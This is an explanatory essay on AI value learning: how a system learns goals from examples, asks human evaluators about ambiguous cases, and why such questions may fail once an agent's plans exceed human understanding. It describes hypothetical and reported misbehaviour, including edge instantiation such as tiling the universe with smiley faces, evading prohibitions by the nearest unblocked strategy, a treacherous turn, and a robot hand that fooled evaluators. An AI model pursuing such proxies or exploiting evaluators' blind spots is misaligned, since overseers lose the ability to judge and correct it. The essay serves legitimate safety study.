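# Asking people what they meant when outcomes are beyond human understanding

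## Learning a goal from examples and asking people about the gaps

Value learning is the part of AI safety research that studies how an AI system could learn its goal from examples instead of from a written rule. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) compares the task to recognising cats in video. Nobody can write down a correct rule for what a cat looks like, but people can train a system to spot one. Similarly, a designer might label many outcomes good or bad and let a learning algorithm find a pattern that fits. But several patterns usually fit. Each is a *goal hypothesis*, and two goal hypotheses can agree on every example the designer supplied while disagreeing about cases that nobody thought to include.

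One remedy is for the system to find a case on which its goal hypotheses disagree and ask a person, the *evaluator*, about it. The answer rules out some of the hypotheses. Such a question, called a *disambiguation query*, works when the evaluator understands the case. But a capable enough system might come up with plans, technologies or states of the world that no person can assess. A slightly wrong goal could also do the most damage in those cases, though whether the two problems begin at the same point is an important open question.

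### A fable about tanks

The usual illustration is a fable in which an army trains a neural network to pick out photographs of forest where tanks are hiding. The network does very well, even on photographs the researchers held back for testing, but fails on new ones. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on sunny days and the empty-forest pictures on cloudy days, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

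This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story going back to 1992 but found no primary source, and the versions contradict each other. In some, the network looks for tanks among trees; in others, it separates American tanks from Soviet ones. The cue it relies on is variously the weather, the angle of the shadows, or a difference in how two rolls of film developed. The essay's best guess is that the story began with a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked a speaker at a conference in the 1960s. Less dramatic cases seem to occur. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) reports a recollection from the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had a classifier that sorted bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. The classifier was using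 the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day the staff had made the slides.

Whether or not it is true, the fable shows how a network can learn the wrong concept without making any mistake about its data. The labels fit "tank" and "bright picture" equally well. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an article on the explanatory wiki Arbital, calls this an *inductive ambiguity*, where more than one fairly simple concept fits the examples and the examples alone cannot settle which one the user had in mind. A person looking at the same photographs might notice both concepts and ask which one was intended, or sketch a tank under a grey sky and ask about that, and a good learner would do the same.

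Computer scientists already had algorithms that query a person to find the exact location of a boundary, but Yudkowsky explains why these may not be enough. Brightness is a very simple concept, so a learner would probably find it first. A standard query algorithm would then refine it by showing the user random fields of pixels at middling levels of illumination. The confused user labels them all "not a tank", and the learner concludes that only very sunny pictures count. The user's answers are all correct, but they don't help, because the queries tested where the line between bright and dim should fall instead of whether brightness was the right concept.

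### "Knows What It Knows" learning

Taylor and colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, put ambiguity identification first among eight research topics and looked for methods that might achieve it. Ordinary neural networks were unsuitable because they tend to be overconfident, and their outputs don't show when the training data left a question open. A Bayesian classifier, which keeps a probability distribution over its own parameters, could do better if one of those parameters tracked how much the light level matters. It would then be uncertain about the pictures that the training data left ambiguous, but someone has to supply the right parameter first.

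An active learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the training data well enough. While more than one remains, it asks a person to label an example that will eliminate some of them. Suppose it is learning to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and in the training pictures all the Soviet tanks were in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. It might find or synthesise a picture of an American tank in sunshine, and the label would rule out the hypothesis that brightness distinguishes the two. The weakness of active learning in 2016 was that most of its guarantees assumed either a very simple set of hypotheses or future cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Taylor and colleagues point out that the second assumption can easily fail, for example if the Soviets learn about the classifier and start disguising their tanks.

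The method that best matches the idea of a learner that asks when it should is older. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined a framework, KWIK for short, in which a learner may decline to answer but may not answer wrongly. For a classifier that gives each case a score, it runs like this:

1. The learner holds a set *H* of hypotheses and keeps those that fit all the labels so far.
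2. A new case *x* arrives, and the learner works out what each surviving hypothesis predicts for it.
3. If the predictions agree to within a small tolerance ε, the learner outputs the prediction.
4. If they differ by more than ε, it outputs ⊥, which stands for "I don't know", and receives a label for *x*.
5. It discards the hypotheses that the label contradicts and waits for the next case.

Formally, some true function *h\** lies in *H*, and every value ŷ the learner outputs must satisfy |ŷ − *h\**(*x*)| ≤ ε. The probability that a run contains even one violation must stay below a chosen δ. The number of times the learner outputs ⊥ must stay below a bound *B*(ε, δ), which ideally grows only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size parameters of *H*.

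Such a bound is easy to derive when *H* is finite and the labels are free of noise. The learner outputs ⊥ only when the remaining hypotheses disagree about a case, and the true label then eliminates at least one of them, so it can output ⊥ at most |*H*| − 1 times. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who the two are. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the learner will say "I don't know" on at most 89 nights and will be right on all the others.

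The learner needs more labels when they are noisy. If the label for a case behaves like the toss of a biased coin, estimating the bias to within ε with confidence 1 − δ takes about (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ) labels. An error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence requires 185 labels for one kind of case.

Unlike most learning theory, KWIK allows an adversary to choose the cases, so its guarantee does not need the future to resemble the past. This matters for a system whose own actions change which cases it sees next. Declining to guess can also lead to better decisions. In another of the paper's examples, an agent must find the cheapest of three routes. An agent that fits a plausible estimate to the first few road costs keeps taking a route that costs 13 and never discovers one that costs 12. A KWIK learner can detect that its data leave one road's cost undetermined, so it explores that road. However,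 never being wrong can require far more questions. For rules of the form "all of these conditions hold", drawn from *n* yes-or-no conditions, a learner that may guess makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may have to output ⊥ on the order of 2^(*n*/2) times. With 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million questions.

The guarantee rests on three assumptions. One is that the set of hypotheses contains a correct one. Li and colleagues left the case where it doesn't as an open problem. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, later relaxed the assumption, but Taylor and colleagues note that the number of labels can then grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear hypotheses. Another assumption is that the set is simple. In 2016 efficient KWIK algorithms existed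 only for sets such as small finite ones and low-dimensional linear functions, which are far simpler than anything that could express a human goal.

The third assumption is that somebody can supply the label. In the original framework, the environment itself reveals the correct output, at worst with random noise that averages away. When the thing to be learned is a goal, a person has to provide the label instead. Jessica Taylor took this approach in a 2016 talk, later published by MIRI as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. In her cat classifier, the true answer for an image is the probability that a human would label it a cat. This is harmless for cats because a picture of a cat is an *answerable case*, one on which the evaluator's answer matches the answer they would give if they understood what happens in it. On a case that is not answerable, a learner that reproduces the human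 label still wins the game as Taylor defined it, even if the label is wrong. But if the aim is to learn the goal behind the labels, one wrong label can ruin the result. The procedure permanently discards the correct hypothesis, and if an incorrect hypothesis happens to fit the wrong label, the learner continues with that one and eventually stops asking.

What follows concerns this third assumption because it is a limit on the evaluator. The other two are serious, and someone who doubts them may think KWIK can't work for human goals at all, but they are limits on the learner, which better algorithms might lift.

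### Why the best-scoring solution tends to be a strange one

A wrong hypothesis causes a classifier to mislabel some photographs, but it causes an agent to seek out whatever scores highest under that hypothesis, which changes the cases that come up.

The standard example comes from Bill Hibbard, who suggested in 2001 that designers train a system to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then build a more intelligent system to produce as much of it as possible. Yudkowsky replied that such a system would fill the reachable universe with microscopic smiley faces. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* explains why the faces would be microscopic. The goal rewards the number of smiles, whatever their size. With a fixed amount of matter, the number of faces is largest when each face is as small as physics allows, so an agent that maximises the number also minimises the size.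 The term "edge instantiation" refers to this tendency of the highest-scoring solution to be an extreme case that people would not count as what they asked for.

Soares draws the same picture with three axes: how many human-shaped things seem happy, how big they are on average, and how much they matter morally. Nearly all human experience, like the training examples, sits in one small region of that space, where the things that seem happy are people about two metres tall whose lives matter. The highest counts lie far outside it, among tiny objects that matter very little. (Hibbard later accepted the criticism.) Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, makes the point more generally. When an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system optimising it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, the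 result can be very bad. He compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

So the problem comes from maximisation as well as ambiguity. An agent that chose at random among all the things that count as smiles would occasionally surprise its designers, but one that maximises will do so systematically.

Asking for less does not obviously help. Arbital's example is an agent told to fill a cauldron, with a score of 1 for at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so that a flood earns nothing extra. The agent can still raise its probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong, so the extreme plan again has the highest expected score. If a designer forbids the best-scoring plan, the next-best plan, called the nearest unblocked strategy, is likely to be a similar one that just escapes the prohibition.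 In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an AI that must make people happy without giving them heroin moves on to cocaine, then to a new drug that is on no list, then to paying humans to administer the heroin.

Arbital presents edge instantiation as a hypothesis about advanced agents, and most of the support for it is argument. Soares gives one small real-world example. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator circuit, and the result was a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby machines, using features of the circuit board that nobody had thought relevant. In the comments on the Arbital article about unblocked strategies, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that maximising an explicit goal plus a list of prohibitions was hopeless. But he took that as a reason to expect that sensible people would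 build something else, such as systems that choose the actions a person would approve of. The reply, which did not settle the disagreement, was that these systems too would end up maximising something over a rich space of options once somebody spelled out the details.

Whether extremes cause trouble also depends on *search reach*, meaning how far from familiar plans an agent can find and carry out options. An agent with little reach can only produce smiles by telling jokes and being helpful, so "make people happy" and "make smiles" lead to the same actions, and the training appears to have worked. Yudkowsky described this sequence in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). In his account, the early results seem to validate the method, and the system makes the smiley faces only once it is clever enough to invent molecular nanotechnology. Taylor's talk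 used the example of a sandwich, which can be tiny, gigantic or poisonous and still technically be a sandwich. She expected such edge cases to become more common and more hazardous as systems search a wider range of options than people are likely, or even able, to consider.

### What the questions were supposed to catch

In his article on ambiguous inductions, Yudkowsky hopes that a good algorithm for spotting ambiguities would help catch edge instantiations, other unforeseen high-scoring solutions, and plain errors of communication.

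In the smiley-face example, suppose the learner has kept both "happy people" and "smile-shaped objects" as hypotheses, and its planner proposes the microscopic faces. The plan scores very high under "smile-shaped objects" and zero under "happy people", so the learner outputs ⊥ and asks the evaluator. The evaluator says no, and the learner discards "smile-shaped objects" and with it the reason for every similar plan. The answer to a well-chosen question is better than a prohibition, which removes one plan but leaves the goal that produced it, so similar plans keep appearing.

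This example is an easy case, though, because anyone can see what is wrong with a universe of microscopic faces once someone describes it.

Yudkowsky warned, however, that "all standard worries about user queries would apply", because the system would be asking the user about an ambiguity that it lacks the data to resolve automatically. One such worry is what to ask first. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists this among the known problems with having an advanced system check things with its user. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and asks whether the happy human-shaped things need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest. It is obvious to a person which of these questions matters, but nothing in the training data indicates it.

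Christiano thought this part of the problem might be milder than it looks. Commenting on Arbital's article about ambiguity, he wrote that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a human would say about two proposed classifications of an unfamiliar image, so the open question was whether the system would be motivated to respect that answer. Someone replied on the same page that easier inferences could indeed guide harder ones, but that a system still learning what a "user" is, or what a user "wants", cannot rely on that knowledge from the start. Christiano's point is strong for pictures of tanks but weaker where the human would answer incorrectly, because the system would then get a wrong answer even if it predicted the human's response accurately.

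Taylor and colleagues discuss the evaluator's competence under a separate heading, the oversight of systems whose behaviour is hard to check, and their main example does not require superintelligence. A program that writes stories might plagiarise, and a much more intelligent human judge could still miss it, because copying a passage takes less work than searching everything the program might have copied from. So an evaluator who is more intelligent than the system may still be unable to judge a case. Cases are harder still when an agent can search so far ahead that people would not see why its plan works even with the plan in front of them (*strong uncontainability*). If two goal hypotheses disagree only on such cases, no answer people can give will separate them, and *residual ambiguity* remains however many questions the system asks.

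Most of these ideas date from 2014 to 2017. Russell made his remark in November 2014, Soares and Yudkowsky wrote in 2015, and the agenda and talk by Taylor and her colleagues came in 2016 and 2017. Active learning, KWIK and Hibbard's proposal are older. The field has since moved on to language models, which now routinely learn goals from examples and ask people about the gaps, though informally.

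Researchers teach a model to decline to answer by fine-tuning it to output a special "I don't know" marker. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) first estimates the model's existing knowledge of each training example, then attaches the marker to the examples for which it has none. More accurate estimates led to better use of the marker by the model. Agents now also ask their users questions in the middle of a task. Spring (2026), a project that maintains tools for Java programmers, describes one such feature, modelled on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The agent stops and offers the user two to four options per question.

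Neither has anything like the KWIK guarantee. The fine-tuning experiments only measure how often a model abstains when it should, and a coding agent asks when its model generates a question, without using an explicit set of hypotheses. The evaluator's task is also easy in both cases. The fine-tuning data include a correct answer for every question, and a user who has asked for software can generally say which of three options they want.

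## The argument that questions fail as the agent's search widens

People could use disambiguation queries both to teach an agent what they want and to check that the plan it comes up with is acceptable. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* treats these as parts of one problem, which remains open until the user, perhaps after a series of further questions, knows that the agent has found a safe plan. The argument that no series of questions can achieve this for a capable enough agent goes roughly as follows:

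1. An agent with more search reach finds options further from the examples that taught it its goal.
2. Goal hypotheses that agree on the examples disagree most about options far from them.
3. People understand those distant options least.
4. So the questions that most need a good answer get the worst ones.

The three premises describe real tendencies, but each has exceptions, and the conclusion needs a further condition that is easy to overlook.

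### What a wider search changes

The smile-making agent, whose unchanged goal works well while it is weak and badly once it is stronger, is a case of what Arbital's *Context disaster* calls the *context change problem*. The article gives a semi-formal version of it. Let *V* be what people truly value and *U* the goal the agent pursues, with zero on the *V* scale standing for never running the agent at all. Early on, the agent chooses from a narrow set of policies, Π₁, and picks the policy π₁ with the highest expected *U*. Later it chooses from a wider set, Π₂, and picks π₂. The problem occurs when:

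- the programmers expect *V*(π₁) > 0;
- the agent also expects *V*(π₁) > 0;
- once the wider set is available, the agent expects *V*(π₂) < 0.

The agent isn't hiding anything here, and the argument about questions doesn't require it to. If the agent already expected π₁ to turn out badly while the programmers expected it to go well, Arbital would call that a treacherous turn, which is a problem of deception.

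Whether a question would help depends on what value the programmers would expect π₂ to have if the agent described it to them beforehand, and the definition doesn't specify this. If they would expect a negative value, they would reject the plan and the agent would learn something about *V*. If they would wrongly expect a positive value, they would approve the plan.

More options can be harmful even when the new ones are no stranger than the old. If *U* is an imperfect copy of *V*, the options with the highest *U* tend to be those where *U* overstates *V*, an effect that Arbital calls Goodhart's Curse. Suppose all the options are equally good and *U* misjudges each by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, error adds about 1.5 points to the highest score among 10 options, about 2.5 among 100, and about 3.2 among 1,000. According to *Context disaster*,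 fixing the problems that show up in a narrow set of options does little to prevent this, because the fixes will tend to miss the extremes that a wider set adds.

In some domains, though, a wider search finds nothing new. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* therefore limits the claim to "rich" problems, where more computing power keeps finding better solutions. Most real-world problems are probably rich. Even tic-tac-toe stops being simple if the agent can act outside the game, for example by going online and paying a bystander to punch its opponent.

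The physicist David Deutsch (2019) gives a different reason for doubt in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. He argues that forcing a mind's creativity into a single channel makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. If so, an agent with one fixed goal might be too poor an inventor to find plans that people can't follow. His evidence is human prehistory, in which he thinks a rigid culture of reward and punishment held back innovation for hundreds of thousands of years. But he is writing about minds that think as people do, and much simpler searches have surprised their designers while pursuing a fixed goal. For example, Bird and Layzell's evolutionary algorithm unexpectedly produced a radio when its only goal was to design an oscillator.

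### Hypotheses also disagree about familiar cases

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* has an example that illustrates the second premise. Someone has a rule for numbers in mind and tells a learner that 3, 5, 13 and 19 fit it and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. The rule could be "odd numbers", "odd numbers from 3 to 19", "prime numbers from 3 to 19" or "only these four numbers", since all of these fit the data. A learner that settles on "odd numbers" will also accept −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which are very unlike the examples.

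However, the four rules also disagree about numbers close to the examples. The number 9 is odd but not prime. If 9 fits the rule, only the two odd-number rules remain, and asking about 21 separates them. If it doesn't fit, asking about 7 separates "prime numbers from 3 to 19" from "only these four numbers". So two questions about small numbers are always enough to identify the rule. The answers also settle whether 9⁹⁹⁹ fits, without anyone having to look at its 954 digits.

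A fifth rule, "odd numbers below a million", agrees with "odd numbers" about every small number, so no question about small numbers can tell the two apart. How much two hypotheses disagree about remote cases therefore matters less than whether they also disagree about familiar ones.

### Distance and difficulty are different things

Some remote cases are easy to judge. Anyone who knows that a product of odd numbers is odd can tell that 9⁹⁹⁹ is odd, and the microscopic smiley faces were just as easy to judge. Familiar cases can also be hard. Arbital's "burrito problem" is to have an AI make a burrito that is safe to eat. A burrito containing botulinum toxin can look exactly like one without it, so a person who judges by appearance will approve both.

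Some ways of asking for help deliberately send people the hard cases. Arbital suggests that an AI could prefer plans made of familiar steps and flag any unfamiliar step for the user to check. If the user asked for a burrito, the AI wouldn't flag buying ingredients and cooking them, but it would flag building the burrito with a nanomachine. This directs the user's attention to where a mistake is most likely, but the user then mostly sees steps they have no experience judging.

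A person may not realise that they don't understand a question. The user in Arbital's tank story labelled the random fields of pixels, although an honest "I can't tell" would have ruled out none of the hypotheses.

### Three ways a plan can be beyond comprehension

People may fail to understand a plan because nobody has explained it, because the explanation would take too long, or because no explanation could succeed, and the consequences differ in each case.

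The air conditioner is the usual example of a plan that nobody has explained. A 10th-century observer who wanted a cooler house might move it somewhere with better weather, or divert a stream through the living room. They would not recognize the blueprint of an air conditioner as a solution, because they don't know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* contrasts this with chess. Nobody could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's exact moves without being able to play at least as well as it did. But its opponents knew all the rules, so they could at least recognise a checkmate. The air conditioner is a case of strong uncontainability, because the blueprint depends on facts the observer doesn't know.

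However, the observer could recognise the solution if someone taught them about pressure and temperature, or if they stood in front of the running machine and felt the cold air. Neither approach works for some plans. An agent's explanation is only useful if people can trust it, and trying out a plan is a bad way to evaluate it if it can't be undone.

The air conditioner also shows that people can understand a plan's result without understanding the plan, since everyone knows what a cool room is. The reverse happened with chlorofluorocarbons, which engineers put in refrigerators and air conditioners from the 1930s. They understood the machines, but nobody realised until the 1970s that the gases would damage the ozone layer. If only the plan is obscure, the evaluator can still answer questions about which results they want, but they depend on the agent to predict correctly what the plan will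 lead to. If the result is obscure, a person can follow every step and still give the wrong answer. A person who understands both may still have no settled view of what the result is worth, and more explanation may not produce an answer.

Some outcomes can be explained to people, but not quickly enough. In the bar example from "Knows What It Knows" learning, the owner might need as many as 89 answers, one per night. If each answer required a month of study, 89 answers would take more than seven years. A group of experts could divide the work, and an evaluator might need less time for each question as they learned more. But an agent that has to act next week can't use an answer that takes a year.

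### Whether anything is closed to people in principle

Philosophers have long disputed the third possibility, that no explanation could ever succeed. In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real. Human minds are also biological products with biases and blind spots, so McGinn thinks nobody should expect them to be able to solve every problem they can recognise.

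McGinn's own example is the link between the brain and consciousness. He takes it for granted that some natural property of the brain explains why people are conscious, but argues that they can never grasp what it is. Through introspection, people can learn about their experiences but not about how those experiences depend on the brain. A general theory of that link would also explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation. Anyone who understood the theory would have to understand what echolocation is like for the bat, which McGinn thinks no human can do. He admits that the long history of failure to solve the problem is only suggestive evidence that people can't solve it.

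McGinn also thinks that a mind can recognise a problem whose solution it could never grasp, just as children often recognise problems whose solutions they can't grasp yet. An evaluator in that position could at least decline to answer.

In *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, Vlerick (2014) responds to such arguments by McGinn, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky. They argue that the human mind has a fixed structure, which limits the thoughts it can have, so some truths must be out of reach. Vlerick accepts the limits but not the conclusion. A mapmaker who owns only black ink cannot draw every possible map of a country, but might still be able to map all of it. Similarly, an alien scientist might describe the world in ways that no human could follow, even if humans could describe every part of it in their own way. Vlerick also accuses his opponents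 of judging the unassisted mind, when people think with a great deal of help.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish having a true theory from feeling that you understand it. Physicists can accurately describe how subatomic particles behave even if nobody can picture a particle in two places at once. So McGinn may have shown that the correct theory of consciousness would never make intuitive sense to people, but it doesn't follow that they could never find it. Vlerick and Boudry claim only to have rebutted McGinn's argument, not to have proved that people can understand everything.

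An evaluator may need an intuitive grasp of an outcome as well as a correct theory of it. Correct equations would let them predict what a plan does. But if the plan creates a kind of conscious experience that no human has had, they might need to know what that experience is like before they could say whether it is good. McGinn's example of the bat gives reason to doubt that humans can have this kind of knowledge.

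Deutsch goes much further than Vlerick and Boudry. He argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate any other. Human brains can therefore think anything an artificial general intelligence can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and technology can equalise both. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* reports his disagreement with the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had written that parts of reality might be beyond human brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch thinks accepting this is like returning to explaining nature by the whims of gods. The article replies that people evolved by natural selection to reproduce, not to understand black holes. On Vlerick's reasoning, this shows why human understanding might have limits, but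 not that it does.

A more direct objection is that someone can compute something without understanding it. In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, one participant says that with an endless notebook and unlimited time he could probably calculate a gigantic value of the fast-growing Ackermann function and still have no sense of what the result meant. Another accepts that he could understand anything if he slowly added better hardware to his brain. But he doesn't think his future self could come back and explain it to him, any more than he could explain to himself in kindergarten what group theory implies for semiconductors. When an interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast pressed Deutsch about people who seem unable to explain quantum computing, for example, he replied that brain damage can be a hardware fault, but that a limitation shared by 24% of the population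 must be a software one.

Deutsch may be right about software, but rewriting it could take years of education, and the limits he sets aside, speed and memory, are the ones that matter most to an evaluator with a deadline. So the argument that questions fail doesn't depend on McGinn being right, because some plans could take longer to explain than people can wait. The dispute matters more for whether people can eventually fix the problem. If Deutsch is right, more time, better teaching and better tools should eventually make any case answerable, but if McGinn is right, some cases never will be.

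### An example with three hypotheses

A small numerical model shows which incomprehensible plans cause trouble. Each plan lies at some distance *x* from ordinary practice, and three goal hypotheses assign it a value:

- *h*₁(*x*) = *x*.
- *h*₂(*x*) = *x* up to *x* = 3, and 6 − *x* after that.
- *h*₃(*x*) = *h*₂(*x*) up to *x* = 5, and 1 + 3(*x* − 5) after that.

The agent learned its goal from examples at *x* ≤ 3, where the three hypotheses agree. People can judge plans up to *x* = 5.

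| Plan | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Can people judge it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| *x* = 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| *x* = 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| *x* = 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 | No |
| *x* = 8 | 8 | −2 | 10 | No |
| *x* = 10 | 10 | −4 | 16 | No |

Suppose the learner asks about the plan at *x* = 4 and the evaluator says it is worth 2. This answer rules out *h*₁ everywhere, including at *x* = 8 and *x* = 10, where nobody can judge. The learner has therefore learned something about plans that no human understands from one answer about a fairly ordinary plan.

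However, no answerable question separates *h*₂ from *h*₃, which leaves residual ambiguity. Every correct answer up to *x* = 5 fits both equally well, so a Bayesian learner can ask as many questions as it likes without changing their relative probability.

What happens next depends on how the agent makes decisions. Say that it can reach plans up to a distance *r* greater than 5, that it has credence *p* in *h*₃ and 1 − *p* in *h*₂, and that it maximises expected value. The best ordinary plan, at *x* = 3, is worth 3 on either hypothesis. The most extreme plan, at *x* = *r*, is worth 3*r* − 14 if *h*₃ is true and 6 − *r* if *h*₂ is true. The agent prefers the extreme plan when

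*p*(3*r* − 14) + (1 − *p*)(6 − *r*) > 3,

which rearranges to

*p* > (*r* − 3)/(4*r* − 20).

To choose the extreme plan, the agent needs a credence in *h*₃ of 0.75 at a reach of 6, 0.42 at 8 and 0.35 at 10, and this threshold keeps falling towards 0.25 as the reach grows. So an agent with a longer reach will gamble on weaker evidence. With a reach of 8 and a credence of 0.45 in *h*₃, it chooses the extreme plan even though it considers *h*₂ more likely. If *h*₂ is true, people get −2 instead of 3.

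A more cautious agent might leave *x* = 3 only for a plan that scores higher under every surviving hypothesis. No such plan exists while *h*₂ survives, so the agent stays at *x* = 3. This is safe, but if *h*₃ is true and the agent's reach is 8, people get 3 when they could have had 10, a loss of 7.

Caution does not protect against wrong answers. Suppose *h*₂ is true, but the evaluator, who can't judge the plan at *x* = 8, says it is worth 10 because it looks impressive. The learner discards *h*₂ and keeps only *h*₃, which favours the extreme plan, so the cautious agent chooses that plan too.

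If *h*₃ were not in the model, the plans beyond *x* = 5 would be just as incomprehensible, but the answer to the question at *x* = 4 would determine their value. Correct answers therefore fail only if, as well as incomprehensible outcomes, there are at least two surviving hypotheses that agree on every answerable case but disagree about which plan is best. If *h*₃ rose by only 0.2 per unit beyond *x* = 5, for example, it would reach just 2 at *x* = 10. The agent would then choose *x* = 3 whichever hypothesis it believed, and the remaining ambiguity would do no harm.

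A learner that prefers simple hypotheses could reasonably give *h*₃ little credence, because the curve was made up for this example and changes direction exactly where people can no longer judge. But some hypotheses diverge at that point for a reason. "What is good" and "what people would call good" agree wherever people judge correctly and can differ where they don't, and neither looks contrived.

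### Whether the two thresholds coincide

As an agent searches more widely, people may become unable to judge some of its options, and the option it prefers may become dangerous. The argument seems most worrying if both changes happen at the same point, because people would then lose the ability to answer the agent's questions just as they began to need it.

Both thresholds depend on search reach, so an agent will tend to cross them around the same time in its development, but other factors can move one without the other. Arbital lists being uncontainable among the properties that are relative to human abilities, while it counts mastery of biology or molecular nanotechnology as an absolute threshold, one that would stay the same however clever people were. Training the evaluators moves the limit of human judgement without changing what the agent can build. Eliminating a bad hypothesis makes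 the agent less dangerous without teaching anyone how its plans work. Both thresholds can also vary by domain, so an agent might be past one of them in chemistry and past neither in accounting.

In the numerical model, human judgement ends at a reach of 5. An agent that is certain of *h*₃ first prefers an extreme plan at a reach of about 5.67, and an agent with a credence of 0.5 in *h*₃ does so only beyond 7. So the argument doesn't require the thresholds to coincide, and they could come in any of three orders.

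As the search widens, the agent might find dangerous plans before it finds ones people can't understand. In a fable in *Context disaster*, a smile-making AI gains control of some simple robots and discovers that it can get smiles by tickling people. Later it learns about heroin. People need no special knowledge to object to tickling or heroin, so a disambiguation query would work on both plans. This order is the most favourable for asking questions, provided that the answers eliminate the hypothesis behind the bad plan. In the fable, the programmers only stop the AI from pursuing that kind of smile by that route. This is like forbidding the plan at *x* = 4 while leaving *h*₁ in place. An agent that still believes *h*₁ will go on to *x* = 8 when it can.

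Alternatively, people might lose the ability to judge before anything becomes dangerous. Arbital points out that even an agent less competent than a human could search a part of a rich domain that humans find hard to follow. For a while, the agent could then find plans that nobody understood but would still prefer ordinary ones. In the model, an agent with a credence of 0.5 does this between reaches of 5 and 7, where it still chooses *x* = 3. Someone who watched only its behaviour would see nothing wrong and might conclude that it was safe to extend its reach. But if the agent asked about the plan at *x* = 6 and the evaluators admitted that they couldn't answer, they would know that they had reached the limit of their judgement while there was still time to stop.

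Finally, an agent might cross both thresholds at once. A single new technology could give it its first catastrophic options and also make them impossible for people to assess. Molecular nanotechnology is the standard example, although people could still judge some of its results, such as the smiley faces. Separate thresholds can also coincide in practice if the agent improves quickly. If its reach goes from 4 to 10 between checks, nobody has a chance to act between 5, where judgement fails, and 7, where danger begins. According to Arbital, rapid gains in capability could cause several context disasters at once.

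The order in which an agent is likely to pass the two thresholds depends partly on the kind of agent. A commenter on *Advanced agent properties* complained that the article seemed to switch between extremely powerful agents and intermediate ones, which are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The commenter wanted methods of control that would work across a wide range of abilities. The order can matter a great deal for intermediate agents, but it hardly matters for extremely powerful ones because they are past both thresholds.

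## Mathematical results on what a limited evaluator's answers can teach

In the model with three hypotheses, one answer about an ordinary plan helped the learner value plans that nobody could judge. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out in general when answers about some cases determine the value of other cases. Unlike "Knows What It Knows" learning, their theory doesn't require correct answers. A mistaken answer can be useful if the learner knows what the person was mistaken about.

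They illustrate this with an experiment that Amodei, Christiano and Ray reported in 2017, in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers thought it was holding the ball and approved. A learner that assumes the viewers saw the hand's position correctly will infer that they want the hand in front of the ball. If it is given what the viewers believed, it can correctly infer that they want the ball grasped.

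### True features and believed features

The theory describes each possible course of events ξ by its *features*, the aspects of it that the person cares about. λ(ξ) lists how strongly each feature is really present. The person may see only part of what happens, or may see everything and still be unable to work out the features, as when someone reads a proof and can't tell if it is correct. So the person makes an observation *o* and forms beliefs, and ε(*o*) lists how strongly they believe each feature to be present. Finally, *R* lists how much they like or dislike each feature. Then

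true value of ξ = ⟨λ(ξ), *R*⟩

feedback on *o* = ⟨ε(*o*), *R*⟩

where the angle brackets mean that you multiply each strength by its weight and add up the results. The weights are the same in both lines, so the person can be wrong about what happened but not about what they want. The features, λ, ε and anything known in advance about the weights together make up a *human belief model*. The learner has this model and the feedback, and must find the weights.

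Suppose a person choosing a refrigerant cares about cooling and illness, with weights (10, *w*). Plan A cools the house and harms nobody, so its true strengths are (1, 0). Plan B cools equally well but thins the ozone layer, and the extra ultraviolet light makes people ill, so its true strengths are (1, 4). The person has never heard of the ozone layer, so they believe both plans have strengths (1, 0) and score both 10, whatever *w* is. If *w* is −5, plan B is really worth 10 − 20 = −10, but the learner can't find this out by asking about A and B, however many times it asks.

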